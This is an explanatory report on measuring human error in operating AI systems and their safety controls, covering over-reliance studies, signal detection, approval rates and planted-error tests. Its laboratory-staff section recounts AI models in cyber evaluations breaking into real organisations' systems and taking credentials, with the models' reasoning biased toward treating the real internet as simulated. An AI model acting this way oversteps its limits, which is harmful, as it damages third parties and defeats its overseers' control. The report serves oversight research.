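# Measuring human error in operating AI systems and their safety controls

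## What counts as human error when people operate AI systems

Human error in operating an AI system is an act or omission that departs from what the task, or the rules for doing it safely, required. An operator here is anyone who uses, supervises or configures the system, such as a patient asking a chatbot about a rash, a programmer watching a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on its own), or an engineer building the sealed environment in which a laboratory tests a new model.

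Many safety controls, the measures that keep AI systems from doing harm, depend on operators. A coding agent may ask before it deletes a file, but somebody has to read the request. A chatbot may show a warning beside a medical answer, which helps only a reader who takes it in. A request that operators approve unread protects very little, however well it was designed. How often operators fail is therefore a safety question, and it is hard to answer because "human error" covers different kinds of behaviour that leave different traces.

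### Wrong use, misreading and bypass

Wrong use happens before the system has produced anything. For example, an office worker who wants an AI agent to delete the old drafts in her own folder might give it access to the whole shared drive. The agent then does what she told it. Badly posed requests and wrong settings both count as wrong use.

Misreading comes afterwards, when the operator takes a wrong output as right or a right one as wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Accepting an output or action that should have been rejected is a miss, and rejecting one that was correct or safe is a needless refusal. When the output is advice, researchers use the terms over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance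 (not following right advice). Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, while trust is a feeling. A person in a hurry can distrust a chatbot and paste in its answer anyway, so a questionnaire about trust will not measure over-reliance.

Bypass means deliberately getting around a control. For example, a programmer tired of permission requests changes a setting so that the agent runs every command without asking. Or she leaves the requests on but approves each one without reading it, so the control no longer serves its purpose even though it still appears as running in every record.

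A misreading, in which a programmer reads a request and misjudges it, is hard to distinguish in practice from a bypass, in which she decides not to read it. The log records both as an approval with a time.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. A slip is a failure to carry out a sound plan, as when an office worker means to tick "this folder" but ticks "all folders". Reason grouped slips with lapses of memory, such as forgetting to turn a filter back on after a test. A mistake is a faulty plan carried out as intended, as when the worker ticks "all folders" on purpose because she wrongly believes the AI agent ignores other people's files. A violation is a knowing departure from a rule or safe practice, usually without meaning harm and often just to save time.

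Wrong use can thus be a slip or a mistake, and the ticked box looks the same either way. Misreading is mostly a mistake. The lawyers did what they intended, but they had a false belief about what the model had given them. Bypass is a violation, with one exception. An operator who has pressed "approve" four hundred times may press it again out of habit before she notices the request. This is a slip, but to an observer it looks the same as a decision not to read.

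Some classifications of error ignore intention. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, uses a scheme from a risk analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that divides errors into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. Its rule-based errors are failures to follow procedure "accidentally or purposely". Combining the two matters little for counting accidents but a lot for choosing how to measure error, because being studied affects deliberate failures very differently from accidental ones.

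People usually do not notice their own slips, so asking about them reveals little, but a researcher can insert a fault and see whether the operator catches it. Operators who commit violations know they are doing so. They may admit it in confidence, but they have reason to hide it from their employer and will probably follow the rules while anyone is watching. An announced test may therefore measure slips fairly well but reveal very little about violations.

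A violation can also occur without any wrong answers, and when it does produce some, the operator's score can still be high. Suppose an agent sends 200 permission requests in a week, two of them for unsafe commands, and the operator approves all 200 unread. She is correct on 198 of them, a score of 99%, but the control has stopped working. She also made only one decision, which covered all 200 requests. If she has switched the requests off, an inserted fault never reaches her. Slips and mistakes should therefore be measured by whether the operator got the answer right, and violations by adherence, meaning whether she used the control as its designers intended.

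### Laboratory staff as operators

Both hurried amateurs and professionals make these errors. In 2026, professionals who test models before release made several of the most consequential ones on public record.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) is the company's own account of how its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company noticed until the review in late July. In one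 exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Over four runs, Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

The account establishes several human set-up errors, all of them wrong use by experts. People on both sides believed a connection was closed when it was open. Anthropic wrote a prompt that presented a falsehood as fact and set no limits on where the model might look. Anthropic also names checks that would have helped but were not done, or not done thoroughly enough: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, and reading transcripts and network records afterwards.

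The account does not establish whether anyone made a slip. "Misconfiguration" fits an engineer who entered the wrong value, while "misunderstanding" fits two teams that each had a coherent but false idea of who would seal the environment. It is also unclear who was to blame. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes internet access as "unintentionally made available" but does not identify who made it available. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an outside service during a similar test, and a Meta spokesman attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

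Anthropic had also deliberately run the models without the misuse filters that ship with its public versions. This was not a violation, because the procedure called for it in order to measure what the bare model could do, but it made the consequences of the set-up error far worse. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The same post records a misreading by staff in a different part of the company. Automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, but the human reviewers responsible for checking the flags dismissed some as false alarms, an example of under-reliance on automation. As a result, the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

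Human error only partly explains the incidents. In July Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own conduct. It withdrew that judgement on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), having concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic still believes that none of the breaches would have occurred without the set-up error that left the environments unsealed.

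### Why incident counts give no error rate

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. That is one run in 23,501, but this isn't a rate of human error, because it counts only runs in which a model did something harmful. If staff leave an environment open to the internet and the model never tries to use the connection, they have made the same error, but it adds nothing to the count. The number of runs is also the wrong denominator, because staff make this error when they configure an environment, and one configuration can serve many runs. The July account doesn't give the number of environments staff set up or the number they left open.

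In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They revealed a fourth incident, from January, which raised the total from six runs to seven. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident known in July had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. Counts of human error leave out the errors nobody notices and those that people notice but don't report.

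Public databases also count some incidents twice. The OECD's incident monitor has one entry on tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), and another on Anthropic's alone, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Irregular told Griffin and Metz that Meta's incident arose from the same issue as Anthropic's. OpenAI's incident, according to the company's description quoted in Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), involved the same partner and also a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. The incidents at the three companies may have come from one human error or several. An incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August would look much the same in a list, but according to Anthropic, the testers in that case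 had deliberately given the model internet access.

Older fields have longer records with the same gap. According to Klotz, human error caused 594 of the 749 incidents (79.3%) that US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens reported to one federal programme between 2009 and 2015, and 86 of 128 (67.2%) in reports to the National Institutes of Health. These figures measure human error's share of reported incidents, not the chance of error per procedure, though he argues that such reports are enough to quantify human error in these laboratories. The 79.3% share would be the same whether staff carried out a million risky procedures in those years or a hundred million, but the chance of error per procedure would differ by a factor of a hundred. The share can also rise without staff becoming less careful. If better equipment halved the 155 incidents with other causes, it would rise to 88%. Causes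 are also uncertain. Of 11 infections that workers acquired in the laboratory, investigators confirmed human error in three, and nobody knew how the other eight had happened.

Ibrahim and colleagues made a comparable count for AI. They took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had three language models label each one, and counted an entry as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The count helps show what kinds of problems reach the database, but it can't show how often people over-rely on AI, because no one knows how many times people used an AI system without incident. The study also uses its own definition of over-reliance, which is reliance "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This excludes a user who checked carefully but still accepted a wrong output.

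### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They should also stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't specify how often an overseer may fail, so a provider who wants to show that the oversight is effective must find a way to measure it.

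An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

### Opportunity, ground truth, random assignment and estimand

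Measuring human error starts with counting opportunities for error, which incident counts leave out. An opportunity is one occasion on which a given error could have occurred. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 500 times in a month, and ten of the requests are for unsafe commands. The operator has had ten opportunities to miss an unsafe command and 490 to refuse a safe one needlessly. If she approved four of the unsafe commands, her miss rate is four in ten, and the 490 safe requests don't affect that rate.

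To count the operator's errors, someone has to know which ten commands were unsafe. Ground truth is the correct answer for an opportunity, established independently of the operator's judgement. A security engineer might run each command in a disposable copy of the system and record what it destroyed. Asking the operator afterwards whether she had approved anything dangerous would miss the error, because the misjudgement that led to the approval would also shape her answer. The misconfigured evaluations had the same problem on a larger scale. Two organisations agreed that the environment had no internet access, but they needed evidence other than their agreement, such as the result of trying to reach an outside address from inside the machine.

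Random assignment means letting chance decide which operators work under which condition. If a company offers a new, more detailed warning to whoever wants it, and the volunteers then approve fewer unsafe commands, the warning may have helped, or careful people may have volunteered. If a coin toss decides who gets the warning, careful operators will be split roughly equally between the groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the warning had an effect. Claims about automation bias also require random assignment. In research, the term applies to over-reliance that occurs because the adviser is a machine. To show that, a study has to give similar people the same wrong advice and randomly label it as coming from an AI system or a colleague.

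The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, stated before anyone collects data. "How often do programmers approve unsafe commands?" is too vague to be an estimand. "The probability that a programmer at this firm, in the first month with the agent, approves a command that would delete data outside the project" is more precise, but it doesn't specify whether to count programmers who have switched permission requests off. Suppose 20 programmers each face ten such commands, and five of the 20 have switched the requests off. The other 15 approve 30 of their 150 commands, or 20%. All 50 of the five programmers' commands go through, so including them raises the figure to 80 of 200, or 40%. The first figure measures how well people judge the requests they see, while the second measures how many unsafe commands get past the control as the firm uses it. A researcher who chooses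 between them after seeing the results can report whichever figure suits.

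## Defining the error rate and the precision it needs

An operator makes an error when she accepts a wrong output from the AI system or rejects a right one. Suppose the programmer from the earlier example, who approved four of the ten unsafe commands among her coding agent's 500 requests, also refused 49 of the 490 safe ones.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (safe command) | 441 correct approvals | 49 needless refusals | 490 |
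| AI wrong (unsafe command) | 4 misses | 6 catches | 10 |

Her miss rate is still 4 in 10, or 40%, and her needless refusal rate is 49 in 490, or 10%. A study needs both rates, because an operator can bring either one to zero by refusing everything or approving everything. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, since she scored 89% but would have scored 98% by approving everything unread.

### Over-reliance and the no-AI baseline

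The same table also applies to advice. Over-reliance is usually the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they don't. If a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. If it has more, people can reject the AI's wrong answer and give a different wrong one, so a study should state whether it counts all their errors or only those they took from the AI.

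Researchers also use looser measures that don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. Ibrahim and colleagues list the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the AI's answer. Someone who estimates 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers who record people's first answers can do better by separating two cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

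No rate in the table shows by itself what the AI contributed. If the programmer would have approved three of the ten unsafe commands had a colleague sent them, working with an agent accounts for only one of her four misses. She may also refuse a tenth of safe commands no matter who sends them. The two rates describe how well the control works, but showing that AI made her worse requires comparing them with her rates on the same decisions made without AI.

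The baseline matters even more for over-reliance, which is by definition an effect of the advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each person judged 20 pieces of praise in each of five conditions, one without AI and four with an AI verdict that was wrong on four of the 20. When tutors saw only the verdict, they got 66.0% of those four items wrong. Without AI they still got 51.6% of such items wrong because the items were hard, so the verdict accounts for about 14 of the 66 points. Chen and colleagues count the 51.6% as over-reliance even though it comes from the condition without AI.

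The baseline should also come from the same period as the assisted work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI-written sentences over several rounds. People working without AI were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last, so comparing late assisted work with the early baseline would have counted the effect of practice as an effect of the AI.

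A person's own first answer can also serve as a baseline, but asking for it may change what she does next. Jain and colleagues cite earlier findings that people over-rely less when they must commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

Many studies have no baseline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, counts 13 studies that measured over-reliance and eight that measured under-reliance, but only about five that compared people's accuracy with and without AI advice.

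### Sensitivity and response bias

Two operators can have the same accuracy and very different miss rates. Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 unsafe and 100 safe commands. Ana refuses 84 of the unsafe ones and 50 of the safe ones. Ben refuses 50 of the unsafe ones and 16 of the safe ones. Both are right 134 times out of 200, but Ana misses 16 unsafe commands and Ben misses 50.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell good from bad (sensitivity) from how readily they reject (response bias, or the criterion). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of overseers who accept or reject AI recommendations, describes sensitivity as "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer". The criterion is the point at which the overseer draws the line between them. Let H be the share of unsafe commands that an operator refuses and F the share of safe commands that she refuses. Then

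d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Ana's sensitivity is 1 − 0 = 1, and Ben's is 0 − (−1) = 1. They are equally good at telling safe commands from unsafe ones. Ana's criterion is −0.5 and Ben's is +0.5, which means that he needs more evidence of danger before he refuses.

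If only one command in 100 is unsafe, as is more likely in real work, Ana's accuracy falls to 50% and Ben's rises to 84%. A manager who ranked them by accuracy would prefer Ben, who misses three times as many unsafe commands. Distinguishing caution from the ability to recognise danger also helps in choosing a remedy. A red banner above every request might make Ben behave like Ana. He would then miss 16 in 100 unsafe commands instead of 50, but he would needlessly refuse 50 in 100 safe ones instead of 16, and he would be no better at recognising danger. Teaching him what unsafe commands look like could reduce both kinds of error.

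Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before declaring a theme present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone. The tools without a recommendation produced no significant shift. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't affect the criterion.

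These estimates are coarse because each participant judged only 20 items, ten of them in training. With so few items, a person can easily refuse every bad one. Researchers have to adjust such extreme scores because z(100%) is infinite. The formulas also assume that the evidence for good and bad items follows two normal curves of equal width. A study should therefore report the raw miss and refusal rates alongside d′ and c.

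### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

Companies that run AI agents can easily count how often users approve requests, because the software logs every click. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure mixes safe and dangerous prompts. If π is the share of prompts that are dangerous, s the share of safe prompts that users approve, and m the share of dangerous prompts that they approve (the miss rate), the overall approval rate a is

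a = (1 − π)s + πm

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and users refuse 300 prompts, for an approval rate of 97%. If the refusals include all 100 dangerous prompts, the miss rate m is 0% and the share of safe prompts approved, s, is about 98.0%. If they include none, m is 100% and s is about 97.0%. Both values of s are believable, so an approval rate of 97% is compatible with any miss rate from 0% to 100%.

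The approval rate, a, puts a lower bound on the miss rate, m, only when dangerous prompts outnumber refusals. If π is the share of prompts that are dangerous, m is at least 1 − (1 − a)/π. At a 97% approval rate, this bound is above zero once more than 3% of prompts are dangerous. If 10% were dangerous, users would be approving at least 70% of them. Few companies know π for their own traffic.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably safe. That may well be right, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly all commands if most were safe. Anthropic also notes that users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but a user can reject a safe plan because she wanted something else. To measure directly how often people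 miss dangerous commands, the company had to plant some in the sessions of paid testers.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Average accuracy can rise while people get much worse at catching the AI's errors. If the AI is right in a share r of cases, the change in people's average accuracy is r times the change on the cases the AI gets right, plus (1 − r) times the change on the cases it gets wrong. The cases it gets wrong therefore carry less weight as the AI becomes more reliable. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a gain of 2 points on the cases it gets right outweighs a loss of 30 points on the rest.

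In the study by Chen and colleagues, seeing the AI's verdict raised tutors' average accuracy only slightly, from 69.6% to 70.3%, because two larger changes mostly offset each other. Per 100 items, the tutors made about 3.6 fewer errors on the 80 that the AI got right and about 2.9 more on the 20 that it got wrong. Average accuracy rose more among people from the recruitment site, from 71.4% to 74.2%, but their error rate on the items that the AI got wrong rose from 53.6% to 75.5%.

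A much larger dataset shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It estimated people's accuracy with and without AI advice, and the accuracy of an alternative procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides if they disagree. Subtracting one of these estimates from another implies that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong. Advice raised accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

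Berger and colleagues recommend the alternative procedure, which was 4.45 points more accurate overall than giving people advice, but the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who had reached the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person in the alternative procedure rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. An organisation that wants the most correct diagnoses might reasonably choose this procedure, but it should not be used by one that employs people specifically to catch the AI's errors.

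They also use signal detection to explain why advice helps so little. People whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to it 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formula for d′ gives roughly 0.4, less than half of Ana's and Ben's sensitivity. People were reluctant to take either kind of advice and were poor at telling good advice from bad.

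Two studies looked for complementarity, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, collected 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers and used high-quality raters to establish whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them and people working alone on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5%, while a majority vote of people working alone was right on 71.3%. The researchers then gave separate groups of about 72 people different kinds of help with these 280 sentences.

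The most effective help was showing people evidence without the AI's verdict. Search results alone made no significant difference. When people also saw quotations that the AI had selected, they were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help, and on 64.0% of the sentences it misjudged, compared with 61.5%. The 2.5-point gain on the misjudged sentences could be chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, but did significantly worse than people without help on those it misjudged. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people working alone, so the average would have hidden both effects.

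Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a wider range of problems. They collected 1,886 items, including science questions, long documents and conversations that might involve deception, and recruited more than 420 people without specialist training. On the items where the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, showing some people its two most likely answers with short explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on items it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

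Xu and colleagues interpret this gap as over-reliance. It isn't over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' definition, because people did no worse on the items the AI got wrong than they did without help. The help just didn't make them much better at catching the AI's errors. The two suggested answers also make the gap harder to interpret, because the second could be right when the first was wrong, and participants tended to fix on the first.

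| Help given | Share of cases the AI got right | Change in human accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict shown to tutors (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | +4.5 points | −14.4 points |
| Verdict shown to online participants (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | +8.9 | −21.9 |
| Advice, ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 77% | about +5.5 | about −5.3 |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 60.5% | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
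| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | 37.7% | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower error rates. In its quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents and made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt the agents' answers. Each time, a team agreed on a first answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, above the 77.6% that a team would have scored by always picking the better agent's answer. The study puts under-reliance at 3.9% and over-reliance at 1.7%.

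The low figure for over-reliance depends on the denominator. Gor and colleagues describe the 1.7% as a share of the times when the team was right at first, and on many of those occasions the agents presumably agreed with the team, so they could not have misled it. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance was above 10%. Under-reliance varied even more. Teams that were wrong at first failed to take one agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time when the other agent backed their wrong answer.

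### Human error probabilities

Human reliability analysis assigns each task a human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri trace the field to a method that the nuclear industry adopted in 1983 and criticise early methods for treating the operator as a mechanical component. Later methods account more fully for performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make errors more or less likely, such as stress, poor training or a badly written procedure.

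*The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Korean method for calculating the probability of human error. Analysts break a procedure into small standard tasks, each with a base error probability. They multiply each probability by weights for the conditions, add the results, and multiply the sum by the chance that the crew fails to notice and correct the error. Suppose a control-room crew must verify an alarm (0.00011), diagnose the fault (0.00216) and move to another procedure (0.00562). The sum is about 0.0079. High stress has a weight of five, which raises it to 0.039. If the crew corrects nine in ten of its own errors, the final error probability is 0.0039.

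Analysts then add the probability that the crew runs out of time:

1 − Φ[ln(time available ÷ time required) ÷ 0.34]

where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. If the crew has 40 minutes for work that should take 20, this is about 0.021, so running out of time is a much bigger risk here than misjudgement. The total is about 2.5%. For values in this range, EMBRACE assumes that the 95th percentile is four times the median. If 2.5% is the median, the plausible range runs from about 0.6% to 10%.

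The base values come from HuREX, a database of how trained crews performed in full-scale control-room simulators. Any one crew faces a given emergency too rarely for researchers to estimate an error rate, but crews read indicators and change procedures in almost every scenario, so researchers can pool attempts by task type. Errors are scarce even after pooling, and six of the information-gathering tasks share a base value of 0.00011, perhaps because crews made too few errors on each to tell the rates apart.

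The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, draws on a wider range of evidence, combining simulator records with operating experience, laboratory experiments and expert judgement from nuclear and other fields. It sorts the results into 27 tables, 20 of which cover one influence each, such as noise, mental fatigue or interruptions. The wider range gives analysts data on conditions that simulators seldom reproduce, but they must assume that, for instance, the effect of interruptions in a laboratory experiment carries over to a control room.

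No comparable set of base values exists for people working with AI. EMBRACE's standard tasks don't include judging whether an AI's proposed action is safe. Jafarli and Al-Douri applied a related method to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which the pilots fought an automated system that kept pushing the nose down. They estimated that stress and poor attention raised the probability of handling the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. They left failures of AI systems to future work because analysts have not yet defined the forms these failures take.

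The available data come from experiments like those above and a few company figures. Using the experimental rates as base probabilities in a safety calculation would be a mistake. Tutors were wrong on 66% of items where the AI misled them, whereas EMBRACE gives trained crews a 0.2% chance of misdiagnosing a fault. The tutors were judging difficult cases without a procedure, while the crews' figure assumes normal conditions and written instructions. The method of counting opportunities for error by type of task would transfer to AI, but someone would have to collect the counts.

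### How many opportunities a study needs

The programmer's miss rate of 4 in 10 is a very loose estimate. Even if her ten decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 12% to 74%. Small studies of rare errors may also record no misses even when the true rate is above zero.

If the true miss rate is p and opportunities are independent, the chance of no misses in n opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so a study needs 299 opportunities without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If one miss occurs, the study needs 473 opportunities. With no misses, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n, so 100 opportunities only show that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that a rate is as low as EMBRACE's 0.00011 would take about 27,000 opportunities without an error.

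Decisions by the same person are not independent. A careless reviewer tends to miss repeatedly, so her twentieth decision adds less information than the first decision of somebody new. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the decisions of one person are no more alike than those of different people and 1 if each person always does the same thing. If every person makes k decisions, the study needs more of them by a factor called the design effect:

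design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. This raises the required number of opportunities from 299 to about 868, which takes 44 people. The AI must be wrong in all 868, because an operator can miss an error only when the AI makes one.

This formula is an approximation. The design effect describes how clustering widens the uncertainty of an average, but a study with no misses contains no information about how misses cluster, so the correlation of 0.1 has to come from earlier data or a guess. If the guess is too low, the study can be too small. Suppose 2% of people approve half of all unsafe commands and everyone else catches them all. The average miss rate is 1%, but a sample of 44 people has a 41% chance of including none of the careless ones and so recording no misses.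 The true correlation is about 0.5, and the study would need roughly 150 people. The formula can also overestimate the number of people needed. If the correlation is 0.1 and miss rates vary smoothly between people (following a beta distribution), a true rate of 1% would produce no misses among 44 people less than 1% of the time, well under the 5% that the study allows. When the correlation is uncertain, recruiting more people is safer than asking each person for more decisions.

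Clustering can greatly reduce a large study's effective sample size. The 1,440 quiz decisions came from nine teams, or about 160 each. If decisions within a team had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 17, leaving the equivalent of 85 independent decisions. Decisions also cluster by test item. If 44 people all review the same 20 unsafe commands, the study has 880 decisions but only 20 commands, and its result may not hold for other commands.

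Comparing two conditions also takes many observations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%, a study needs about 200 independent opportunities for a miss in each condition. If each person makes 20 decisions, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs about 580 opportunities, or 29 people, per condition. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Xu and colleagues found that sending uncertain items to people improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points, or about four items out of 952, and they estimated their chance of detecting such an effect at 5.4%.

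These opportunities arise slowly in ordinary work. If 1% of permission requests are dangerous, a company would have to collect about 87,000 requests to find 868 dangerous ones, and someone would have to determine whether each request was actually dangerous.

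## Planting known errors to see whether people catch them

Researchers who plant errors in an operator's work don't have to wait for real ones. They know in advance where the errors are and decide how many each person gets, so nobody has to sort through 87,000 permission requests to find the dangerous ones. However, they have to choose which errors to plant, where and how often, and each choice can change the result.

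### How to run a planted-error study

Suppose a firm wants to know how often its programmers approve coding-agent commands that would delete data outside the project. A hospital testing doctors who read an AI's diagnoses would follow much the same steps.

1. Choose the faults. The agent's own past mistakes are the best source, because people may find invented ones much easier or harder to spot. The firm should also use several different commands.

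2. Fix the ground truth. Two security engineers who aren't taking part judge each command separately, and the researcher drops any on which they disagree. The engineers should also confirm that a careful programmer could recognise the danger from what is on her screen. If she couldn't, a miss reveals a fault in the display.

3. Set the number and position. The number depends on how precise the estimate must be and how rare the errors should seem. A random draw should fix the position of each error before the session starts, so that neither the programmer's pace nor the researcher's judgement affects it.

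4. Keep the faults harmless. The safest way is to change only the text that the programmer reads, so that clicking "approve" never runs the planted command. Somebody should test this beforehand. Anthropic and Irregular also believed that their test environments had no internet access.

5. Mix the faults with ordinary work. A planted request should look like the others, take as long to appear and fit the task at hand. A request to delete a database gives itself away if the project has no database.

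6. Record the responses to both planted and ordinary requests. A catch means little if the programmer also refuses many safe requests. The record should also show whether each planted request reached the screen, since some programmers may have switched requests off.

7. Debrief. The researcher asks first whether anything seemed odd, and only then explains what was false and why. A doctor who has read a planted misdiagnosis shouldn't go home believing it. An employer should also promise in advance not to punish anyone for a miss.

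The result depends on several assumptions, which the firm can partly check.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones | People catch invented errors much more or less often than the agent's own past mistakes |
| People don't recognise the test | They say at the debriefing that they did, or they refuse far more requests after the first planted error |
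| The position of the error has nothing to do with the person | People who met the error late worked faster, or had less experience, than people who met it early |
| The errors are too few to change how people work | A group that gets more of them also refuses more ordinary requests |

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic ran a study of this kind before it made auto mode the default for many users of its coding agent. Auto mode replaces permission prompts with a classifier that blocks commands it flags as dangerous, so the company needed to know how well people blocked dangerous commands when prompted.

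Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage.

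The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). They missed about 86% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 11% of the same ones. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the design effect for repeated decisions is 1, but decisions about the same command could still be correlated. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the result depends heavily on how recognisable they were.

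Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Anthropic interprets this as a decline during the session. That may well be right, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the command's position at random.

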